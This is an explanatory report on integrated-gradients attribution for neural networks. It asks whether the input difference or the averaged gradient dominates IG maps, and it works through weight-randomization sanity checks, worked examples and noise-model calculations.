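# Does the input difference or the gradient dominate integrated-gradients attributions?

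## What two factors make up an integrated-gradients score?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target.

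Each IG score is the product of two numbers. The first is the difference between the feature's value and a reference value, which is the same for any network, trained or untrained. The second is the network's average gradient for that feature, which is roughly how strongly the output responds when the feature changes. Since 2018, critics have argued that for images the first number largely determines the scores, so a picture of the scores mainly reproduces the photograph and reveals little about the network.

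### Attribution maps

An image classifier takes an array of numbers, typically three per pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue), and returns one score for each class. An attribution method picks one of those scores, usually that of the correct class, and gives each input number a share of it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these shares an attribution map when they keep the layout of the input. People usually view the map as a heatmap, with red where a feature raises the output and blue where it lowers it. For colour images, they often add up each pixel's three shares first.

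An IG map is useful only if it carries information about the network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The large scores fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with negative scores inside the lesion and positive scores around its edge. They concluded that the network relies on the lesion's boundary. In a chemistry model, they noticed that several atoms of one molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led them to find a flaw in the network's architecture. Both conclusions assume that the pattern of scores comes from the network. But a visible lesion also differs from the retina around it, so some of the concentration on lesions may come from the photograph itself.

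### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The simplest attribution method is the plain gradient. For an output $F$ and a feature $x_i$, it is the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) was an early paper to use gradients for saliency maps of image classifiers. Its maps used the gradient's absolute value, which, as Ancona and colleagues note, hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

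Gradient-times-input multiplies the same derivative by the feature's own value:

$$x_i \times \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Practitioners debug a linear model's prediction by looking at each coefficient times the value of its feature. For deep networks, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justified the analogous product, gradient times input, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate uses the gradient at the input and treats it as constant all the way to zero.

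The same paper reported that the multiplication substantially improves saliency maps. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues agreed that it often makes the maps sharper, but said it was unclear how much of the sharpness came from the original image, a question that was later disputed.

### Why IG averages gradients along a path

A slope measured at one point can badly misrepresent a longer journey. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable,

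$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a function that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Take $x = 2$ as the input. The function is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and gradient-times-input is 0 as well. Yet $x$ is the only variable there is, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A method that gives it no credit has plainly missed something.

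Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it happens in large networks too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as the input changes step by step from a reference image to the full photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely moves, so gradients at the full photograph may be small even for pixels that the prediction depends on heavily.

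IG deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the input. In the one-variable example, the input goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input difference is 2, so their product is 1, which equals the change in output.

The general method needs a starting point, the baseline $x'$. It is an input meant to represent the absence of any signal: often a black image for pictures, and for text a vector of zeros in place of the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. IG draws a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and lets a parameter $\alpha$ run along it from 0 to 1. The score of feature $i$ is then

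$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)}_{\text{input difference}} \times \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha}_{\text{averaged gradient}}$$

The integral is an average because $\alpha$ covers an interval of length one. In practice, implementations approximate it with a sum over finitely many points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which is more strongly nonlinear.

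The input difference can look like an extra that someone added to make the maps prettier. In fact it follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, feature $i$ moves at the speed $x_i - x'_i$, and at every moment it changes the output by its speed times the partial derivative at that point. Adding these small changes along the line gives the score. Adding the scores of all the features gives the total change in output between the two ends:

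$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated-gradients scores add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline to the input, a property called completeness. It holds for any baseline if the network is differentiable almost everywhere, as networks built from ReLUs and pooling operations are. If the computed scores do not add up to this change, the sum used to approximate the integral has too few steps.

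Economists used the same formula before anyone applied it to neural networks. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies IG with the Aumann–Shapley rule for dividing the cost of a joint project. Under that rule, each participant pays for the quantity it demanded, at a price equal to the average marginal cost as everyone's demand grows proportionally from zero. The input difference corresponds to the quantity and the averaged gradient to the price.

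Both factors depend on the input and the baseline, but only the averaged gradient also depends on the network. The input difference can be computed from the input and baseline alone, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) stress in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that it is independent of the model's parameters. The averaged gradient depends on the input and baseline because they fix the line along which IG takes the gradients.

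How much the input difference can vary depends on the data. Pixels take many values between dark and bright. The atom types in the chemistry model, by contrast, were yes-or-no entries with a baseline of zero, so the input difference was 1 for every type present. Any variation among the scores of the types present therefore had to come from the averaged gradient.

### An example by hand

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has a partial derivative of $2x_1$ for $x_1$ and a constant 3 for $x_2$. The value of $x_1$ is $4\alpha$ on the line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(4, 0.5)$, so the derivative for $x_1$ is $8\alpha$, and its average between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ is 4.

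| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input difference | 4 | 0.5 | |
| Averaged gradient | 4 | 3 | |
| IG score | 16 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Gradient at the input | 8 | 3 | |
| Gradient-times-input | 32 | 1.5 | 33.5 |

The output is 0 at the baseline and $16 + 1.5 = 17.5$ at the input, so the IG scores sum to the change in output, as completeness requires. Gradient-times-input overshoots because it applies the final slope of 8 to the whole distance, even though the slope was lower for most of the way.

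The first IG score is more than ten times the second. The averaged gradients, 4 and 3, are close, but the first input difference is eight times the second. Most of the gap between the scores therefore comes from how far the features moved rather than how strongly the function responds to them. The formula doesn't determine which factor matters more, and with other numbers the gradients could account for most of the gap.

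A second small function, which Sarpong and Commey use, shows what happens when features interact. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The derivative for each feature is the value of the other, which grows from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. Each feature therefore scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, the change in output. Gradient-times-input would give each feature a score of 1 and count the joint effect twice. A pixel's averaged gradient can thus depend on all the other pixels, and it also depends on the baseline. With $(1, 0)$ as the baseline, the scores become 0 and 1.

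### The linear case

For a linear model, $F(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$, the gradient is the same at every point. Averaging changes nothing, and the IG score reduces to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i \,(x_i - x'_i),$$

the weight times the input difference. With a zero baseline this is gradient-times-input. Here the two factors come apart completely, the weight belonging to the model and the difference to the data.

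Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The weights show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, where it would return \$10 rather than \$1.05. But if the investor had put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first would account for \$105,000 of the resulting \$115,000 and the second for only \$10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the comparison of weights local and the comparison of contributions global, and both are correct answers to different questions.

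Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, lets the user choose whether to multiply by the input difference. Its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page lists an option named `multiply_by_inputs`, which is on by default. With the option on, Captum's source code multiplies the averaged gradient by the input minus the baseline. With it off, the code returns the averaged gradient alone. The documentation, following Ancona and colleagues, calls this second version local, though a plainer name is IG without the multiplier.

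With the multiplier switched off, the averaged gradients do not in general add up to the change in output. In the worked example, they sum to 7, while the output changes by 17.5. Completeness no longer holds, so the user can't use it to check the number of steps.

### Comparing two maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a weight-randomization test to measure how much a map depends on the network. The test computes a map for a trained network, replaces some or all of the weights with random values, and computes the map again for the same image. If the method depends on what the network has learned, the two maps should differ substantially. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at a time, down to the input, until no trained weights remain. The test became central to the criticism of IG because IG's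 maps still showed the outline of the photographed object after several stages of randomization.

Measuring whether attribution maps "differ substantially" first requires deciding how to treat the signs of the scores. A signed map distinguishes positive scores from negative ones, while an absolute map keeps only their size, so strong evidence for the class looks the same as equally strong evidence against it. The signs also help separate the two factors, the input difference and the averaged gradient. With a black baseline, no pixel is below its reference value, so the input difference is never negative and every negative score gets its sign from the averaged gradient. Brightness could therefore have affected the size of the negative scores inside the retinal lesion, but their sign came from the network.

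Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the order of pixels by score is in two maps, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. If three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 in one map and −3, 2 and −1 in another, the rank correlation is −1 for the signed scores but 1 for their absolute values.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the mean, variance and covariance of their pixel values. Identical maps score 1. Because SSIM uses neighbouring pixels together, it is sensitive to shared outlines and textures. Rank correlation does not capture these, since shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged.

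When a randomization test keeps the image and baseline fixed, the input difference is the same in the maps from the trained and randomized models, and only the averaged gradient can change. How much of the map does the input difference determine, given that it does not depend on the model?

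## What would it mean for the input difference to dominate?

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on black. They then computed gradient-times-input maps on an image of a 3 for several of the digits the network could have chosen. The 3 is clearly visible in every map because its outline comes from the image, but the colours change with the digit the map is for. In the map for 7, pixels expected in a 7 tend to be red, and pixels a 7 would lack tend to be blue.

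Whether the input dominates these maps depends on what "dominate" means. It could mean any of four things:

- The input difference decides which scores are exactly zero.
- The input difference accounts for most of the variation in the size of the scores.
- The input difference decides whether a score is positive or negative.
- The input difference decides what a person sees when looking at the map.

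One of these claims can be true while another is false, and researchers often don't say which one they mean. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, write that the input's structure dominates the gradient "especially for sparse inputs", meaning images in which most pixels are zero. For such images, much of the effect could come from the zeros alone.

### Zeros and signs

If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, its input difference is zero, so its score is zero under any network. *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) reports that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, about four-fifths of the scores are therefore fixed at zero regardless of training. Other pixels can also score zero if the network ignores them, because their averaged gradient is then zero.

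Photographs usually contain fewer pixels that are exactly black. A nearly black pixel can still get a large score, but only if its averaged gradient is large enough to make up for the small input difference.

The sign of a score, however, depends only on the averaged gradient when the baseline is black. When Sundararajan and Taly randomized the weights of an MNIST network, the scores for different parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative, even though the image and the baseline stayed the same.

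With other baselines, both factors can affect the sign. A mid-grey baseline makes the input difference negative for dark pixels and positive for bright ones. Word embeddings can have both positive and negative entries, so their difference from a zero baseline can also take either sign.

With a black baseline, the averaged gradient determines the sign of each colour channel's score, but it may not determine the sign of the sum of a pixel's three channel scores, which is often all a map shows. Suppose the averaged gradient is 1 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue. A pixel with a red value of 0.9 and a blue value of 0.1 gets a total of 0.8, while a pixel with those two values swapped gets −0.8. The gradients are the same for both pixels, so the totals differ in sign only because the colours differ.

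### How to divide the variation in size

We can compare how much the input difference and the gradient each vary from one feature to the next. Comparing their sizes is meaningless because those depend on the units of the input. If a programmer stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every input difference becomes 255 times larger and every gradient 255 times smaller, but the attribution scores stay the same.

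Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Write $d$ for the size of the input difference, $g$ for the averaged gradient and $s$ for the score. For every feature with a nonzero score,

$$\log |s| = \log d + \log |g|.$$

In the earlier two-feature example, the ratio between the scores was 10.7, which is the product of a factor of 8 from the input differences and a factor of 1.33 from the averaged gradients. On a log scale, the input differences account for 88% of the gap and the gradients for 12%.

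With many features, the variance of the log scores measures their spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log |s|) = \mathrm{Var}(\log d) + \mathrm{Var}(\log |g|) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log d, \log |g|).$$

If the two factors vary independently, their covariance is zero and each has a clear share of the total. Otherwise, both factors share the covariance term, which is positive if features with large input differences also tend to have large gradients, and negative if they tend to have small ones.

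The same example shows that the averaged gradient can depend on the input difference. The function contains the term $x_1^2$, whose gradient averages $x_1$ along the path from 0 to $x_1$. Doubling $x_1$ doubles both the input difference and the averaged gradient, so the score quadruples. The gradient's share therefore doesn't measure what the network contributes independently of the input.

The log scale also leaves out zeros, because zero has no logarithm. It treats a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 as equal to a drop from 1 to 0.1, even though only the larger drop would be noticeable on most heatmaps.

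### What if the gradient were pure noise?

A useful benchmark is a network whose gradients contain no information. If two such networks were used to explain the same image, any similarity between their attribution maps would have to come from the input difference. The calculations below, which are original to this report, estimate how similar the maps would be.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the gradient maps of the two networks, with every entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The calculation assumes that the gradients are independent of the image and have the same variance at every pixel. A linear model with random normal weights satisfies both assumptions exactly. Adebayo and colleagues point out that IG applied to a random linear model returns a noisy version of the input image.

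The absolute maps are $d|u|$ and $d|v|$. Let $m$ be the mean of $d$ over the pixels and $V$ its variance. The size of a standard normal number has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, and its square has a mean of 1. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d|u|,\, d|v|) = \frac{2}{\pi}\big(V + m^2\big) - \frac{2}{\pi}m^2 = \frac{2}{\pi}V,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(d|u|) = V + m^2 - \frac{2}{\pi}m^2 = V + \Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\Big)m^2.$$

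The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, since both maps have the same variance. With $c = V/m^2$, which measures how uneven the brightness is relative to its mean, the correlation becomes

$$r = \frac{c}{\frac{\pi}{2}c + \frac{\pi}{2} - 1}.$$

If all pixels are equally bright, $c$ is 0 and so is the correlation. As the brightness becomes more uneven, the correlation rises towards $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, but never exceeds it. A clearly higher value in a large image would mean that the noise model is wrong, for example because both networks have large gradients in the same places.

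For signed maps, the expected correlation is zero because the covariance of $du$ and $dv$ is the mean of $d^2$ times the means of $u$ and $v$, which are both zero. This holds for any image, however uneven its brightness. The same pair of maps can therefore show a substantial correlation if the researcher discards the signs and none if the researcher keeps them.

On the log scale, the input difference outweighs the noise when the variance of $\log d$ exceeds that of $\log |u|$. For a standard normal $u$, the variance of $\log |u|$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, so the standard deviation of $\log d$ must exceed about 1.11. Since $e^{1.11}$ is about 3, brightness would have to vary by roughly a factor of three in either direction around its typical value.

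The table applies both measures to four simple pictures with a black baseline. The last two columns cover only the non-black pixels.

| Picture | $c$ | Correlation of absolute maps | Standard deviation of $\log d$ | Input's share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels equally bright | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% black, the rest equally bright | 4 | 0.58 | 0 | 0% |
| Brightness spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 45% |
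| Half the pixels at 0.05, half at 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.45 | 63% |

The picture that is 80% black has the highest correlation, but all of it comes from the black pixels, which score zero in both maps. Among the remaining pixels, the input difference explains none of the variation in scores, so the expected correlation is zero.

Real digits also contain grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, so some similarity remains when the black pixels are excluded. Sundararajan and Taly measured an average rank correlation of 0.424 for absolute products of this kind on the non-black pixels of MNIST images. Their figure isn't directly comparable with the Pearson values in the table.

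When brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, random gradients account for 55% of the log variance and the input accounts for 45%. So a map can visibly resemble its image even when the input difference explains less than half of the variation in size. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied photographs by random vectors and concluded that the input dominates the product, but their similarity measures do not divide the variation between the input and the gradient.

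The formula also covers colour images whose three channel scores are summed, provided that the channels' gradients are independent and equally variable. Then $d$ is the square root of the sum of the three squared input differences.

### What a viewer sees

Pixel-by-pixel correlation can understate how similar two maps look, because people don't examine pixels one at a time and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Blurring the map gives a rough idea of the effect.

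Suppose an image consists of 5-by-5-pixel patches, each with a single brightness, and the brightness of the patches is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the gradient is pure noise, the correlation between two absolute maps is 0.30, as in the table. Averaging each map over the 25 pixels of each patch removes most of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.92. The averaged maps closely follow the brightness of the image, even though the gradients are pure noise.

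The averaging works because absolute values are never negative. In a signed map, positive and negative scores largely cancel within a patch, so the expected correlation stays at zero after averaging. A viewer might still recognize the object in a signed map, because bright regions contain strong reds and blues while black regions stay blank. This may be why the 3 is visible in all of Gupta and Arora's maps despite the changing colours.

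Display choices matter too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums each pixel's three channel scores, takes the absolute value, and caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme scores don't dominate the colour scale. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in gradient maps, uses the same cap because it found that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest.

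Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which for single-channel images with a black baseline comes entirely from the network. The cap probably also removes more variation from the gradient than from the input, since brightness has a maximum and gradients don't. Both steps make the input image more prominent in the final picture without changing the underlying IG scores.

*SmoothGrad* also warns that multiplying by the input can copy edges from the image into the attribution map. If a white region borders a black one, the product can have a sharp edge there even if the gradient is the same on both sides. An edge in an IG map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that edge.

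### How real networks depart from the noise model

The noise model describes some untrained networks reasonably well. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a three-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with random normal weights. They proved that with enough filters, its gradient map is approximately a set of independent normal numbers with equal variance. In their experiments, the gradient maps of a random three-layer network with 256 filters and of VGG-16, a much deeper image classifier, also looked like random noise.

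The theorem concerns the gradient at the image itself, whereas IG averages gradients along a path. For the three-layer network, the two are the same if the baseline is zero. The network has no bias terms, so multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from the zero baseline to the image, and its average equals the gradient at the image.

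Some random networks behave differently. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern tends to be the same throughout a uniform region and to change at an edge, so the gradient map shows the image's edges even when the filter is random. An IG map of this network can therefore show edges through both of its factors, the input difference and the gradient. This doesn't happen to the gradient in the model of Nie and colleagues, because its many filters have independent random weights in the output layer.

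Training weakens both assumptions. Nie and colleagues expect trained weights to favour particular pixels, which would let the gradient highlight the ones relevant to the class. Gupta and Arora observe that the large entries of a trained network's gradient are somewhat sparse.

The input has less influence on the map if the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. For the picture whose brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation between the trained network's absolute map and a random network's falls from 0.30 to 0.10 if the trained network's gradient is normal noise on a random fifth of the pixels and zero elsewhere.

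Completeness also rules out gradients that are unrelated to the input. If the gradient were noise, the scores would sum to zero on average. But they must add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline to the input. When the output for a class is much higher at the input than at the baseline, the positive scores must outweigh the negative ones.

Gupta and Arora estimated how strong this link is for gradient-times-input. They scaled the image and the gradient to length 1, multiplied them entry by entry and added up the results. On real data, the sum was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the chosen class. For two independent random vectors with 10,000 entries, it would typically be around 0.01 in size. The link is much stronger than chance, but most of the gradient's pattern is still unexplained by the image.

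Dependence between the input difference and the gradient can also make a map look more like its image. Suppose that a trained network's gradients are noise whose typical size is proportional to the pixel's brightness. For the same evenly spread picture, the correlation with a random network's absolute map then rises from 0.30 to 0.35. This extra similarity comes from the trained network's gradients, but it looks like further evidence that the input difference dominates.

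## Why do the maps still show the image after the weights are randomized?

Much of the criticism of IG goes back to a test on a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, and computed attribution maps of the photograph as they went. The IG maps still showed a recognizable bird after several blocks had been randomized.

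The image could persist for two reasons. The input difference stays the same when the weights change, so multiplying the gradient by it may copy the photograph into the map. Or the gradient itself may follow the photograph's edges, in which case the outline would appear even without the multiplication.

### How the 2018 study randomized its networks

For experiments on everyday photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained to classify the images in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 93.9% of the test images. They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST, which contains images of digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains images of clothing. One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a test accuracy of 99.2%. The other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every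 unit of the next layer, and it reached 98.7% on MNIST.

For Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues carried out the cascading randomization in 17 steps, starting next to the output. Each step replaced all the filter weights, biases and normalization variables in one block with values drawn from a truncated normal distribution. They repeated the test with a uniform distribution and got the same results. In a second version of the test, they randomized a single layer and left the rest of the network trained.

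Every map was scaled to run from −1 to 1 before it was compared with the original. This removes the overall size of the scores, so the scores in a map no longer add up to the change in the network's output. The paper argues that the scaling doesn't affect how people perceive a map. That is probably right, but the scaling also means that the test can't detect a change in the total.

The comparison used rank correlation on both signed and absolute maps. For the ImageNet photographs, it also used SSIM and a measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize edge directions in each small cell of an image.

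Adebayo and colleagues compared the IG maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with maps of random noise to find out what a low score looks like. The average rank correlation was below 0.001 for both signed and absolute maps, and SSIM and HOG were below 0.005. High scores therefore mean that two maps have something in common, but two IG maps of the same photograph always have the photograph in common, which the noise maps didn't contain. Zero is a reasonable benchmark for the plain gradient, but the benchmark for IG should be noise multiplied by the image, which can produce a substantial correlation between absolute maps.

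### What happened to the maps

The plain gradient maps changed as the weights were randomized. The maps from gradient-times-input and IG still looked like the originals, and they were also similar as measured by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. These measurements are plotted as curves, with no table of values.

By contrast, the signed maps' rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For Inception v3, the signed curves for the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and IG lie on top of each other.

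Randomizing the weights doesn't change the input difference, so the score for an input number keeps its sign exactly when its averaged gradient does. Randomizing the output layer scrambles which internal features count for the class and which count against it, so the signs of the scores are no longer related to the original signs, even though most of the network is still trained.

The structure of the input also remained visible in the gradient-times-input and IG maps when only one layer was randomized, whichever layer it was.

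The paper's results for IG and gradient-times-input were therefore mixed, because the look of the maps and the ranking of their scores led to different conclusions. The plain gradient passed the paper's tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed for a different reason. It discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized.

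Readers could easily miss this distinction. One NeurIPS reviewer summarized Adebayo and colleagues' submission as showing that IG and Guided Backpropagation both give very similar explanations whether or not all the weights are random. That is accurate for Guided Backpropagation, but it ignores the collapse of the signed correlation for IG.

The similarity scores don't always match the paper's conclusions either. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation had some of the highest SSIM scores after randomization, yet the paper classifies Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights. A high score on one measure therefore isn't enough to determine whether a method depends on the model.

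### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights can't classify anything, so it is an extreme comparison. Adebayo and colleagues also compared each normally trained network with one of the same architecture trained on shuffled labels. They shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8, and the network could reduce its error only by memorizing individual images. They trained it until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, while its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

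They then computed maps for the same test images from both networks. The plain gradient maps changed substantially. The IG and gradient-times-input maps also changed, mainly in their signs, but the digit was still clearly visible. The paper warns that an analyst could mistake the maps from the shuffled-label network for legitimate explanations.

The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the black background has a score of zero in both networks. Fashion MNIST showed a similar effect. The study didn't include ImageNet in this test, so it provides no evidence about large photographs.

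One reviewer wasn't fully convinced that the maps for a network that memorizes pictures should differ from those for a network that classifies them, because the same features may help with both tasks. If so, even a perfect explanation would highlight some of the same pixels for both networks. The weight-randomization test avoids this problem because a fully random network has learned no features.

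### How the multiplication copies the image

Adebayo and colleagues use a linear model with random weights to explain why IG maps resemble the input. The model's gradient map is white noise. Its IG map is a noisy copy of the input image, because IG with a black baseline multiplies each random weight by the brightness of the corresponding pixel.

The paper prints the IG score for this model as *half* the weight times the input difference. The half is a slip. It comes from an extra factor of $\alpha$ inside the integral, which appears if one differentiates with respect to the original input instead of the point on the path:

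$$\int_0^1 w\,\alpha\, d\alpha = \frac{w}{2}, \qquad \text{but the correct integral is} \qquad \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = w.$$

Completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output, shows which formula is right. If $F(x) = 3x$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises by 6, so the score must be 6. The printed formula gives 3. This error halves every score, so it doesn't change the pattern of the map or the paper's conclusion.

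The linear model accounts for the main results of the randomization test: the absolute maps before and after randomization share the image's bright and dark areas, but their signs are unrelated. It also fits the close match between gradient-times-input and IG, whose rank-correlation curves coincide on the MNIST perceptron.

But neither the linear model nor the study's experiment with random vectors can show what a real network's gradients contribute. In both, the gradient is unrelated to the image, so the image can enter the map only through multiplication.

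### How the gradient can show edges by itself

The gradient of a network with ReLUs depends on the image, because the image determines which units are active, and inactive units pass no gradient back. In the single-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Let unit $j$ compute

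$$z_j = 2x_{j-1} + x_j - 2x_{j+1},$$

and let the output be the sum of all the $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$. Each pixel feeds three units, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = -2a_{j-1} + a_j + 2a_{j+1},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the row is dark on the left (brightness 0.2) and bright on the right (brightness 0.8). Where the brightness is constant, $z_j$ equals that brightness, so the unit is active. The two units that straddle the edge are inactive, because $z_4 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1.6 = -1$ for the last dark pixel and $z_5 = 0.4 + 0.8 - 1.6 = -0.4$ for the first bright pixel.

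The table shows the resulting gradients and IG scores with a black baseline, assuming the row continues unchanged on both sides. The network has no biases, so the averaged gradient equals the gradient at the image. The table's last two rows show the effect of changing the sign of every weight in the filter.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
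| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| IG score | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, signs reversed | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| IG score, signs reversed | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat areas, even though one is four times as bright as the other, and it changes only near the edge. With the signs reversed, only the units at the edge are active, so the gradient is zero everywhere else. The plain gradient map therefore shows the edge, even though the filter is untrained and the gradient isn't multiplied by the input.

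In this network, the input difference makes the bright area score higher than the dark one, while the gradient marks the border between them. In a photograph of a bird, however, the border of a bright area is also an edge, so either factor can produce the bird's outline. An outline in an IG map is therefore not enough to show that the input difference produced it.

The filter also misses many edges. If the right side had a brightness of 0.25 instead of 0.8, every unit would stay active and the gradient would be 1 at every pixel. The same happens if the row goes from bright to dark. A single random filter responds to only some edges, depending on their contrast and direction, so a network needs several different filters to respond to more of them.

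It is less clear how much this matters in a deep network. The paper only suggests that a similar principle may hold when convolutional layers are stacked. The proof by Nie and colleagues suggests otherwise, since the gradient of their random network approaches pure noise as the number of filters grows. The strength of the effect probably depends on the architecture.

Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which randomly initialized convolutional networks provided useful features for classification, and work in which such a network removed noise from a picture after training on that picture alone. Some image processing is built into the architecture, and an attribution map can reflect that processing without reflecting anything the network learned. They consider such a map useful only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

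There is some evidence that maps without the multiplier can also survive randomization in larger networks. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases in images, used 40 images of apple plants to measure the rank correlation between SmoothGrad maps from the trained network and those from partly randomized versions of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image and doesn't multiply them by the input.

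| Layers with random weights | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.746 | 0.392 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.808 | 0.365 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.321 | 0.291 |
| Whole network | 0.256 | 0.177 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map regardless of what the classifier has learned. The high correlations in the first two rows are weak evidence for this, since most of the network is still trained and the maps may be similar because they share those trained layers. The last row is better evidence because the correlation is still 0.256 with no trained weights and no input multiplier. Some structure from the image or the architecture must therefore be reaching the map through the gradients.

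### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It needs no training and has no access to the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps of Inception v3 for three photographs and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. They warn that, because of confirmation bias, someone who sees an object's edges highlighted may take them for the evidence behind the classification, even when the picture comes from an edge detector.

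This is a good argument against judging attribution methods by how sensible their maps look. It is a weaker argument against IG in particular, because the methods that most resembled the edge detector were Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A second comparison has the same limitation. The study set everything except the edges of a photograph to zero and recomputed the maps, and the maps that looked much the same as before came from Guided Backpropagation and one of its variants.

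The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues had several doubts about the analogy:

- One reviewer found the maps only somewhat similar to the output of an edge detector and thought that the differences could reflect the model. The same reviewer called the convolutional analysis "rather hand wavy" and noticed that many parts of the bird that weren't edges also appeared in the maps.
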